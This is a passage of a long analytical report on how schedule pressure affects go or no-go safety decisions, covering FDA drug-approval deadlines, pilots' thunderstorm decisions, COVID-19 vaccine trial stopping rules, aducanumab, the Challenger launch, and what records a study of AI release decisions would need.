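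Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin later found that people underestimate the next danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened, according to the abstract quoted by the security writer Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. A review team could therefore describe a near miss by what would have happened with slightly worse luck, instead of recording it as a successful test.

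### Outside the classroom

Testing students with a made-up company, rather than managers, may not be the main weakness of these experiments, though it is the usual complaint. The executives in the study of decision aids also persisted with failing products. Liang reports that a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012) found that escalation did not depend on whether participants were undergraduates, graduate students or working professionals.

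The use of hypothetical money is a more serious worry, because what people say they would do about a failing project may be a poor guide to what they actually do. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) on the sunk cost effect, the closely related tendency to continue because of what one has already spent. Participants showed the usual effect when they answered questions about imaginary situations, but when the same people made choices in a behavioural task, past spending made them less inclined to continue.

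Incentives can also keep a bad project going without any error of judgement. In *Gambling in Risk-Taking Contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2020) studied a task in which managers compete for a prize and decide when to halt a project that loses value on average. A manager who is behind wins nothing by stopping, but might overtake the leader by carrying on. In theory, losses are greatest when the project is moderately bad, because a terrible one offers little hope of catching up. Participants took excessive risks in every version of the task. Changing how the company rewards managers might remove this motive to continue, but training them to notice their biases would not.

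There is little evidence from working organisations. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested two well-known recommendations in one such organisation. It found conditional support for having one person start a project and another later decide whether to continue it. The other recommendation, reducing the risk of project failure, did not reduce escalation. An experiment with executives and, with conditions, a study in a real workplace therefore both support bringing in a new decision maker. Liang's results suggest that this person may be less useful when the product has only just missed its threshold.

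Few of these studies follow the same people through a series of decisions, although managers at a company that releases several products a year face such decisions repeatedly. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester began to address this gap with two experiments on innovation managers. They found that having persisted with a failing project affects later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one. A past mistake may therefore influence how managers interpret the next test results.

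None of the experiments described here varied the launch date. The spacecraft manager was short of time in every version of the story, so the comparison shows the effect of luck, not of the schedule. A researcher could test the effect of the date by telling half of a group of executives that customers already know it, giving everyone the same test results and counting how many in each half delay the launch. But the executives would still be deciding alone and in less than an hour, with no colleagues who had spent years on the product and no customers to face if they stopped it.

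## Statistical studies of decisions made close to a deadline

Some organisations make the same kind of go or no-go decision hundreds of times, sometimes close to a deadline and sometimes well before it. Researchers can compare the outcomes of decisions made just before the deadline with the outcomes of the rest. Most of this work concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. Its reviewers are independent of the company selling the drug, but they also work to deadlines.

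### The drug review clock

Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it wanted to review a new drug. After manufacturers and patients' groups complained that it was too slow, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and the agency would have a deadline for each application, counted from the day it arrived. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which offer something existing treatments don't, and 12 months for standard ones. A 1997 law cut the standard deadline to ten months.

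The FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, and that no law requires the agency to meet the deadline. But missing the goals could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). A review that has overrun can't count towards the 90%, so staff have less reason to hurry it. Approvals should therefore cluster just before the deadline and become less frequent afterwards.

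Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated how likely a drug still under review was to win approval. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was about 17 times the model's baseline, compared with 2 times in the fourth month and 1.5 times in the eighth. There was no such peak before the law set the deadline.

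The best evidence that the deadline caused the bunching comes from 1997, when Congress shortened it from 12 months to ten. Under the 12-month deadline, approvals of standard drugs peaked in month 12, at about 12 times the baseline, and month ten was unremarkable. Under the ten-month deadline, approvals in month ten rose to about 8 times the baseline, and those in month 12 fell to about 4 times. A tendency for difficult drugs to take about a year to review would not explain this shift. The drop after the new deadline was less clear, and the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish month ten from the two months after it.

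### Safety problems after approval

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the finding in the same journal. The 2012 study covers a longer period and gives a fuller set of estimates.

The study included 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. The researchers compared drugs approved in the deadline month or the month before it with drugs approved at any other time. The odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high for the drugs approved just before the deadline, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. These drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts. Manufacturers discontinued particular dosage forms of them somewhat more often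 too, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate for them is very imprecise. The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawal odds ratio and 1.2 to 8.7 for the black-box warning odds ratio. If 2% of other drugs are eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.92 implies a withdrawal rate of about 12% for drugs approved near the deadline, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 39%.

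Drugs approved close to a deadline might cause more problems later even if nobody rushed the reviews. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, but worrying trial results lead to questions, meetings and more analysis, so a drug with such results is still under review when the deadline approaches.

Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. They also matched drugs approved just before the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times, and compared them with drugs approved after a similar length of review before the law existed. This last comparison best tests the rival explanation, because difficult drugs presumably took longer then as well. The association remained, but medicine and drug monitoring had changed between the two periods. None of the adjustments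 measures how worried the reviewers were about each drug, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out hidden differences.

Some evidence suggests that haste could lead FDA reviewers to approve a good drug with a poor warning on its label. Reviewers usually settle the label's wording at the end of the process, and in a 2003 government survey FDA staff described rushing to finish labels and having too little time to consult outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Among these drugs, those approved close to the deadline also seemed less likely to go before a committee, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

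### The FDA economists' rebuttal

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 study had left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added the variables they thought necessary, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

FDA officials later tried to predict safety problems from the information available before approval. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues studied more than 200 drugs submitted after November 1997. Of these, 11 were later withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received new black-box warnings. Approval close to the deadline predicted neither outcome, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory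 specialists.

With so few withdrawals, the study could easily have missed a real effect. If half the drugs had won approval near the deadline and nine of the 11 withdrawals had come from that half, a simple test would still have fallen just short of conventional significance. The researchers also concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems from the data they currently receive. But their analysis covered only information that is easy to quantify, such as the size of the clinical trials. Such information wouldn't capture a reviewer's doubts about an odd result in one trial.

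Another team's figures are closer to Carpenter's. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near the deadline had safety problems at 1.90 times the rate of the others (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). The study recorded many more events, 123 over a median of 11.7 years, but only three were withdrawals, as HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* reports. The rest were black-box warnings and safety communications. The study therefore supports an association with safety problems in general but provides little evidence about the sevenfold odds of withdrawal.

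It also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of problems. A quick review therefore isn't necessarily careless. Perhaps drugs that are easy to assess get through quickly, as the rival explanation predicts.

The FDA had an interest in defending its reviewers, but its economists' objections about data and confounding are reasonable. The studies show convincingly that deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. They make it plausible that rushing led to some later safety problems, but they don't establish how many. Because they include only drugs that reached the market, they can't show how often a deadline led the FDA to approve a drug it would otherwise have delayed.

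### Approvals in December and before holidays

A deadline can affect decisions even if nobody has formally set one. For *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) collected drug approval dates from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, more than twice the average for the other months. Approvals also rose in the last third of each month.

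Official targets don't explain the surge, because they run from the date of each application and their lengths differ between countries. The FDA's budget year doesn't explain it either, since it ends in September. In the week before Thanksgiving, approvals rose only in the US. In the week before Lunar New Year, they rose in the Asian countries but not in the US or Europe. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a break, and that they approve drugs instead of rejecting them because people judge agencies by the number of approvals.

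Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs approved for the same diseases in other months. The US estimate is less certain than the European one. With the full controls, the 95% interval runs from roughly no difference to 51% more reports for the US, compared with 6% to 32% more for Europe. The analysis also counts a drug once for every disease it is matched to, which may make the estimates look more precise than they are.

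Widely used drugs generate more adverse reports, so the researchers adjusted the US figures for market size, and the difference remained. They also checked whether December drugs were harder cases, and found that they were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target and hadn't spent unusually long under review. In years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, each December drug had more adverse reports, which is consistent with heavier workloads leading to worse reviews. These checks address the possibility of harder cases better than the studies of formal deadlines do, although a drug can have weak evidence without being novel or slow to review.

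The researchers also tested whether companies were timing their weakest drugs for a December decision, hoping for a lenient review, by working out when each US application was due for a decision. Drugs due in December had no more adverse reports than others, so companies' timing doesn't seem to explain the result. But drugs due in December were presumably also more likely to be approved that month, so if the December rush were making reviews worse, they should have had at least slightly more reports. The effect may have been too diluted to see, because many decisions don't arrive on the due date. Still, something other than haste about the drugs actually approved in December could explain the difference.

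Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the US and Europe. This assumes that haste caused all the extra reports and that the drug caused every reported death, although a report records only a suspicion. The researchers also couldn't measure how many patients benefited from the approvals. One of their proposed remedies is to hold drugs approved in a rush for a second review in January. An agency that tried this would learn how many of its approvals it wanted to reverse once the rush was over.

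### Late aircraft and thunderstorms

Airline pilots arriving in bad weather also make go or no-go decisions, and researchers can observe both the pilots who go ahead and those who don't. In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) matched flight tracks with weather radar around Dallas on nine stormy days in 1997. They found nearly 2,000 encounters between arriving aircraft and storms, and in about two-thirds of them the aircraft flew through the storm instead of around it.

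Air traffic controllers had a rule of thumb that pilots generally avoid rain of level 3 or above on a six-level scale. More than 25 km from the airport, late aircraft flew through such rain in 14 of 36 encounters (39%), compared with 31 of 175 (18%) for other aircraft. Closer to the airport, nearly all aircraft flew through the weather they encountered, whether or not they were late.

"Late" here meant that an aircraft had already been in the air at least 15 minutes longer than scheduled for that point in the trip. Storms can cause such delays by forcing aircraft to wait or take a longer route. On a day with widespread storms, a pilot may be late and also have no clear way around them. An aircraft that has been flying longer than planned also has less fuel for another detour. The comparison separated heavy weather from light, and distant encounters from near ones, but it didn't adjust for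 how much room pilots had to avoid the storm or for how severe the heavy weather was.

The encounters weren't independent either. Several aircraft might meet the same storm within minutes, and pilots were more likely to fly through if another aircraft had recently used the route. The difference between 39% and 18% is therefore less certain than a standard significance test indicates, and is at best suggestive evidence of schedule pressure. The study also didn't compare what happened to the aircraft afterwards, so it shows only that pilots running late chose to fly through more often, not that they made worse decisions.

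### What a study of AI releases would need

No comparable public dataset exists for AI. Developers publish release dates and system cards, but rarely their original target dates. AI also has no equivalent of the drug agencies' databases of adverse effects, which contain the same kind of report for every product over many years.

For each planned release, a researcher would need:

- the target date, recorded before the safety tests began, and every later change to it;
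- the stop criteria in force at the time, with all test results, including failed runs and tests cut short;
- the decision, whether that was a full launch, a restricted release, a delay or a cancellation, and any waiver;
- a judgement of how risky the model was likely to be, made before anyone knew how close the decision would come to the date;
- harm after release, measured in the same way for each model and adjusted for how many people used it.

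The original target date matters because a developer chooses the actual release date after seeing the test results. A model with serious problems will tend to come out late, so comparing models by their actual dates would repeat the weakness of the drug studies. Some target dates depend on events unrelated to a model's safety, such as an annual conference that the company booked a year ahead. A study could compare models that happened to finish training shortly before such an event with models that finished well before it. This would come closer to an experiment, provided the company didn't choose which model to hurry.

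There may be too few releases for statistical studies to work soon. If 10% of ordinary launches cause a serious problem and schedule pressure doubles that to 20%, a study would need about 200 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twelve developers releasing five models a year each would take almost seven years to produce 400 launches, and by then both the models and the tests would have changed a great deal.

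Studying individual safety findings would be quicker, since one release can produce dozens. A developer's internal records could show how serious testers first thought each problem was, how many days remained before the target date, and whether the team fixed the problem, postponed the fix or accepted the risk. If teams accepted more problems of the same initial severity as the date approached, that would be direct evidence that the standard was slipping. Testers may also give lower severity ratings near the deadline, so someone who doesn't know the date would need to rate a sample again. Outsiders could do the study only if a developer volunteered its records or a regulator could demand them.

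## Clinical trials and the vaccine timetable of 2020

A drug must go through clinical trials before it reaches the FDA, and the organisers of a trial decide before the first patient enrols which results would make them stop. Few industries write their stop criteria in so much detail. In 2020 the makers of COVID-19 vaccines had to apply their stop criteria while the US president was telling voters that a vaccine might arrive before the election.

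### How a trial sets its stopping rules

The sponsor, the company responsible for a trial, first writes a protocol that sets out who can take part, what the researchers will measure, how many patients or cases of illness they need to observe, and when they will analyse the data. It registers the trial publicly before enrolling anyone, so outsiders can later compare the results with the plan. To change the plan during the trial, the sponsor has to write a dated amendment.

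In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the sponsor's staff know who gets the drug and who gets a placebo. At planned interim analyses, an independent statistician gives the unblinded results for each group to a data monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians. The board compares the groups and recommends that the sponsor continue, pause or stop. The sponsor normally hears only the recommendation, so executives who want to keep to the schedule can't reinterpret bad results as they come in.

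The board can recommend stopping a trial because the drug is harming patients, because it has almost no chance of proving effective (futility), or because it already clearly works. Stopping for benefit brings the launch forward, so the rule for it has to guard against declaring success too soon. But there is a good reason to allow it. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* points out that continuing the trial would deny patients in the control group a treatment that works.

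### Why early looks need stronger evidence

Researchers often express the difference between two groups as a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error. If a drug does nothing, z still lands beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other 5% of the time. Someone who analyses the data once, with 1.96 as the cutoff, therefore has a false positive rate of 5%. Someone who looks five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as z passes 1.96, has a false positive rate of about 14%. (Five separate trials would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, but the five looks share much of their data.)

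In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a correction that trials still use widely. With five equally spaced looks, the trial stops at look k only if z is beyond 2.04 × √(5/k). This keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% by demanding far stronger evidence early on:

| Look | Share of data | z needed to stop | Equivalent p-value | Smallest effect that stops the trial |
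|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 | 0.6 |

The last column shows effects as multiples of the effect the designers hoped for, in a trial with a 90% chance of detecting that hoped-for effect. At the final look the cutoff is close to the ordinary 1.96, so the sponsor gives up little for the chance to stop early. Software such as Stata calculates the boundaries for other numbers of looks.

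The same column shows a drawback of stopping early, because trials that do so tend to overestimate the drug's effect. If the true effect is 1, the trial can stop at the second look only if chance has made the effect look at least 1.6 times as large. A strict boundary makes early stops rare, but it doesn't prevent the overestimate when they happen.

*Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for a study by Bassler and colleagues, describes this practice as stopping "at a random high". The study, published in 2010, compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that hadn't stopped early. On average, the relative risks in the stopped trials were 0.71 times those in the others. If the other trials found that a drug cut the risk of a heart attack by 20%, the stopped trials would typically have found a 43% reduction. The exaggeration was greatest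 in trials with few events, and a formal stopping rule didn't reduce it.

Some of that gap comes from the comparison itself. Trials that run to the end are also a selected group, because those with the luckiest early results have already stopped. *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring* (Schou and Marschner, 2011) examines the effect of leaving stopped trials out of reviewers' averages, as some researchers recommend. Neither side of that debate disputes that an individual trial stopped early for benefit tends to overstate the benefit.

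### A vaccine before the election

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began the final-stage trial of their vaccine on 27 July 2020. Volunteers received two doses of vaccine or placebo, three weeks apart. The companies scheduled their analyses by the number of volunteers who caught COVID-19, with the first after 32 cases and the final one after 164. At the first analysis, they could announce success if no more than about six of the 32 cases were in the vaccine group, according to STAT's *Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech is strongly effective* (2020).

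A split of six to 26 would mean an efficacy of 1 − 6/26, or 77%, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 92%. A vaccine with a true efficacy of only 60% would have passed this interim analysis about 15% of the time, and the companies would have announced an efficacy of at least 77%. The rule was statistically valid, but chance could easily have inflated the estimate.

Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, had predicted a result in October. President Trump often said that a vaccine might be on the market before the election on 3 November (Medical Xpress, *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine*, 2020). Pfizer therefore had its own date to meet, and the president, who had more power, had named one soon after it.

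On 8 September nine vaccine makers, including Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and AstraZeneca, signed a joint pledge to ask for authorisation only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective by the standards of expert regulators such as the FDA. The pledge contained no numbers, so how much it restrained the companies depended on what the FDA required.

The FDA can let people use an unlicensed product in a crisis by granting an emergency use authorisation. In the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), it set out the evidence it wanted first:

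- an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%;
- a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose;
- well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for serious side effects for at least a month;
- enough severe cases, generally five or more in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine didn't make later infections worse.

The FDA also said it expected to hold an open meeting of its outside advisers before authorising any vaccine.

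Two months of follow-up gave side effects time to appear and let the agency check that protection didn't come only from the body's first, short-lived immune response. The wait also ruled out authorisation before the election. Pfizer's first volunteers received their second dose around 17 August, so they couldn't reach two months until mid-October, and most volunteers had joined the trial later.

White House officials objected to the two-month requirement, according to RAPS's summary of a House subcommittee's findings. Their opposition delayed the guidance for several weeks (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2020). But the FDA had already given individual companies the same advice. On 6 October it published a summary of that advice in the appendix to a briefing document for its advisers, *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020). It issued the full guidance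 a few hours later (RAPS, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, 2020).

The guidance was explicitly nonbinding, so the FDA could have authorised a vaccine on less evidence without a formal waiver. Publishing the standard made that much harder to do quietly. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine division, said in an FDA (2020) statement that openness about the criteria was "critical to building public confidence".

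### What Pfizer changed

Medical experts had criticised the planned interim analysis at 32 cases as too early, and other vaccine makers planned to wait longer, according to Fortune (2020). In late October, Pfizer and BioNTech decided to drop that analysis. William Gruber, who led Pfizer's vaccine trials, told STAT that the companies also had their laboratory stop confirming cases and leave the samples in storage while they talked to the FDA, which knew about the decision.

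Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) set a new minimum of 62 cases for the first interim analysis. The laboratory resumed testing on 4 November, the day after the election, and found that the trial already had 94 cases. The monitoring board analysed all 94 on 8 November, and the companies announced the next day that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. STAT calculated that at most nine of the cases could have been in the vaccine group. Even with nine, the lower bound of the 95% interval for efficacy would be about 79%, compared with 43% for the weakest passing result at 32 cases.

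The final analysis, which Pfizer and BioNTech reported on 18 November, put efficacy at 95%. The companies applied for authorisation two days later, the FDA's advisers met on 10 December, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December. By then the companies had amended part of the plan, but the FDA's conditions had survived:

| Rule | What happened | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| First look at 32 cases | The companies raised the minimum to 62 and the board looked at 94 | The companies, after discussion with the FDA |
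| Efficacy measured from seven days after the second dose | The companies kept this and added secondary measures from 14 days | The companies, with FDA approval |
| Median of two months' follow-up | The FDA kept this | No change to agree |
| Open meeting of outside advisers | The FDA held it before deciding | No change to agree |

Even the two-month rule was open to interpretation, because the median follow-up depended on which volunteers were counted. Pfizer had planned for 30,000 volunteers and later raised the number to about 44,000. Those who enrolled late lowered the median, so the companies would have to wait longer if the FDA counted everyone. Gruber said Pfizer's November estimate assumed that the agency would accept two months of data on half of the original number, and that this was still under discussion. In the end the FDA relied on about 37,600 volunteers with a median follow-up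 of two months.

Changing a stopping rule mid-trial is normally a bad sign, but this amendment made the rule stricter, and the companies adopted it before they knew how the cases divided between vaccine and placebo. The regulator took part, and the companies published the revised protocol.

The decision to leave stored samples untested is harder to judge. The first interim analysis was due after a set number of confirmed cases, and the companies controlled the laboratory that confirmed them. They could delay the analysis by pausing the tests, without knowing anything about the results. The monitoring board could protect the comparison between the groups, but it could not prevent such a delay.

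### The claim that Pfizer waited on purpose

Trump accused Pfizer of holding back the announcement until after the election. The accusation came up again in 2025 through GSK, a British drug company that had hired Philip Dormitzer, one of the scientists behind Pfizer's vaccine. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) wrote to Dormitzer and quoted GSK's account of conversations with him in November 2024. GSK said he had described a decision involving Pfizer's three most senior research executives to "deliberately slow down clinical testing" so that it wouldn't finish before the election.

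Dormitzer denies this. He said he and his colleagues did "everything we could" to reach the FDA as early as possible, according to Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data* (2025). He later called the allegation a "false conspiracy theory" in a letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn't Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025). GSK's account is second-hand, comes from a competitor, and concerns conversations four years after the events.

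The undisputed facts are consistent with Pfizer wanting stronger evidence after the experts' criticism, wanting to avoid announcing a result days before an election, or both. STAT reported that the original plan would probably have produced data in October. An October result would have changed the news before the election, but it probably wouldn't have brought anyone a vaccine sooner, because the companies didn't expect to have the two months of safety data until the third week of November.

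If the allegation were true, a political date would have distorted the trial by slowing it down. The usual remedies for schedule pressure are designed for cases where everyone wants to go faster. A protocol that set a time limit for the laboratory to confirm cases would have protected the timing from pressure in either direction.

### AstraZeneca's pause

After a volunteer in Britain developed an unexplained illness, a standard review process triggered a worldwide pause in vaccinations in AstraZeneca's trials on 6 September, according to the University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020). The pause did not require proof that the vaccine had caused the illness. Independent committees examined the safety data, and regulators in each country decided when vaccinations could restart.

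The British trial resumed on 14 September, and Brazil, South Africa and Japan followed over the next few weeks, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *AstraZeneca resumes US COVID 19 vaccine trial* (2020). The FDA didn't allow the US trial to restart until 23 October, so the US hold lasted 47 days, compared with eight in Britain. The FDA may have been more cautious, or slower to get and review the data. Either way, it didn't match the British decision, despite the company's timetable and the president's.

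This stop criterion held, but it was relatively easy to obey. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine clinical trial resumes at UW* (2020) explains that such pauses are common in clinical trials. Pausing therefore didn't amount to admitting that the vaccine was dangerous. The company could also reverse the pause without recalling a product. In terms of the cutoff model, delay was a small loss compared with cancelling a launch, and the possible harm was serious.

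### Aducanumab

The vaccine result should not be credited to the drug approval system as a whole, mainly because of how the FDA handled the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab a few months later. Biogen had tested the drug in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,650 patients. It ended both in March 2019 after a planned futility analysis of their combined data (*Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*), so the stopping rule had worked as intended.

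Six months later Biogen announced that the prediction of failure had been wrong. More data showed that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined more slowly than those on placebo. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that their scores on a scale of dementia symptoms worsened by 1.35 points, compared with 1.74 for placebo. The difference was about 0.4 points on a scale that runs from 0 to 18. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* notes that the high-dose patients in ENGAGE did slightly worse than the placebo group.

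Biogen had some grounds for reopening the question. Combining the two trials makes sense if the drug has much the same effect in both, and the results of these two were diverging. The company had also changed the protocol partway through so that carriers of a gene linked to Alzheimer's could receive the full high dose. But picking the better of two trials after seeing both is risky. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking successful in any one trial, it will look successful in both of two trials about once in 1,600 attempts, and in at least one about once in 20.

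In November 2020, 10 of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against Biogen's drug aducanumab and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, a review of Alzheimer's treatments. They were worried by the conflicting trial results and by brain swelling, a side effect. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 under its accelerated procedure. This let it rely on the drug's removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, instead of proof that patients did better. Three advisers resigned, and the FDA's acting head asked for an independent investigation into contacts between Biogen and agency staff.

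In April 2022, after the approval, Medicare (the US health insurance programme for older people) limited coverage of the drug to patients in randomised trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024, citing other priorities and denying any concern about safety or effectiveness, as *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* records.

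Nobody waived the futility rule or needed to, because it governed only whether the trials continued. After they ended, Biogen reinterpreted the results and the FDA accepted a different measure of success. A trial's stop criterion can therefore be fully obeyed without keeping the product off the market. Biogen was not the only party with an interest in approval, since patients had no other treatment to slow the disease. But the FDA could have insisted on another trial before approval, and it chose to ask for one afterwards.

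### Why the vaccine criteria held

The monitoring board kept Pfizer's executives from seeing the results as they came in. Albert Bourla, the chief executive, learned the outcome only on 8 November, and the board gave the companies few details. That alone would not have protected the launch decision from schedule pressure, because a board only makes recommendations about a trial, and the question in October was when to put a vaccine on the market.

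The decision to authorise the vaccine belonged to the FDA, and its veto was probably the most important safeguard. Pfizer couldn't legally sell the vaccine in the US without authorisation, so it gained nothing by announcing that the data were good enough. But a veto protects the public only if the people who hold it are willing to use it. In the case of aducanumab, the FDA had similar powers, but its leaders wanted to approve the drug and overrode the agency's advisers.

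Publishing the trial protocol let outside experts criticise Pfizer's planned interim analysis at 32 cases while the company could still change it. Vaccine makers also had a commercial reason to support strict rules. They needed hundreds of millions of healthy people to agree to an injection, and a vaccine that seemed timed to the election would have been hard to sell. A company has much less reason to welcome a delay when customers want its product immediately, whatever the risks.

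The vaccine also turned out to be highly effective. Waiting delayed Pfizer by a few weeks and strengthened its case, so the company did not have to cancel a product in which it had invested heavily. The criterion would have been much harder to uphold if the first 94 cases had pointed to an efficacy of 45%, just below the FDA's minimum, while hospitals were filling up and no other vaccine was available.

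Other fields may also find the method hard to copy. A vaccine trial has a placebo group and a harm that doctors can count, and its stopping boundaries come from decades of statistical work. Organisations without those advantages could still publish their criteria in advance and let outsiders see the results before executives do, but a company that can launch without approval cannot recreate a regulator's power to block the launch.

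## Investigations of spaceflight launch decisions

When NASA flew the space shuttle, it chose the launch dates, wrote the stop criteria and made the go or no-go decisions itself, and no outside regulator could veto a launch. After the two fatal shuttle flights, investigators reconstructed those decisions in great detail. They could question people under oath and read memos written before anyone knew the outcome. Such an inquiry can show who knew what and when, but not how often similar decisions ended well.

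### How NASA cleared a shuttle for launch

The shuttle programme had four levels of management. Contractors, at Level IV, certified in writing that their hardware was ready. NASA's project managers, at Level III, reviewed the contractors' work and reported to the programme manager in Houston, at Level II. About two weeks before launch, the head of spaceflight at NASA headquarters, at Level I, chaired the final flight readiness review. Forty-eight hours before launch, a Mission Management Team took over, and it met again the day before launch. Senior managers relied mostly on what the level below them chose to report.

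NASA used two kinds of stop criteria. Launch commit criteria were limits on conditions such as wind and temperature, which staff checked during the countdown. A launch constraint was an unsolved technical problem that NASA had to deal with before the next flight. Constraints therefore required engineering judgement, usually weeks before launch, and managers could waive them.

### The constraint on the booster seals

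Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Most of what follows comes from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June.

In December 1982 NASA classified the joint as having no reliable backup, meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. The joint therefore broke a programme rule on redundancy, so NASA needed a waiver to keep flying. A headquarters official, Michael Weeks, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two programme officials told investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection.

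From early 1984, gas damaged the rings on many flights. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that the gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so NASA accepted some erosion as safe. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the gas reached the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded in July with a launch constraint.

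Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that, to him, a constraint meant managers had to "address" the problem at the readiness review and check whether the latest damage was within their experience. Recurring damage was therefore a reason to stop under the written definition, but a reason to continue under Mulloy's because it was familiar.

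The project manager who had imposed the constraint waived it for six flights in a row. He said that he had waived it for Challenger too, though the Commission found no record of that. NASA's rules required project managers to report constraints to Level II, but this one did not appear in any readiness review document. He could therefore lift it without explaining himself to anyone senior, and the criterion did not hold by the test set out at the start of this report.

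### The night before the launch

The O-rings sealed less well in the cold. On a flight in January 1985, with the joints at 53°F (12°C), black soot got past two of the main rings. Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring followed the metal as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. In flight, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition.

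On 27 January 1986, with overnight temperatures forecast in the low twenties Fahrenheit, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

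Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that nobody outside management spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and the company rejoined the call to recommend a launch.

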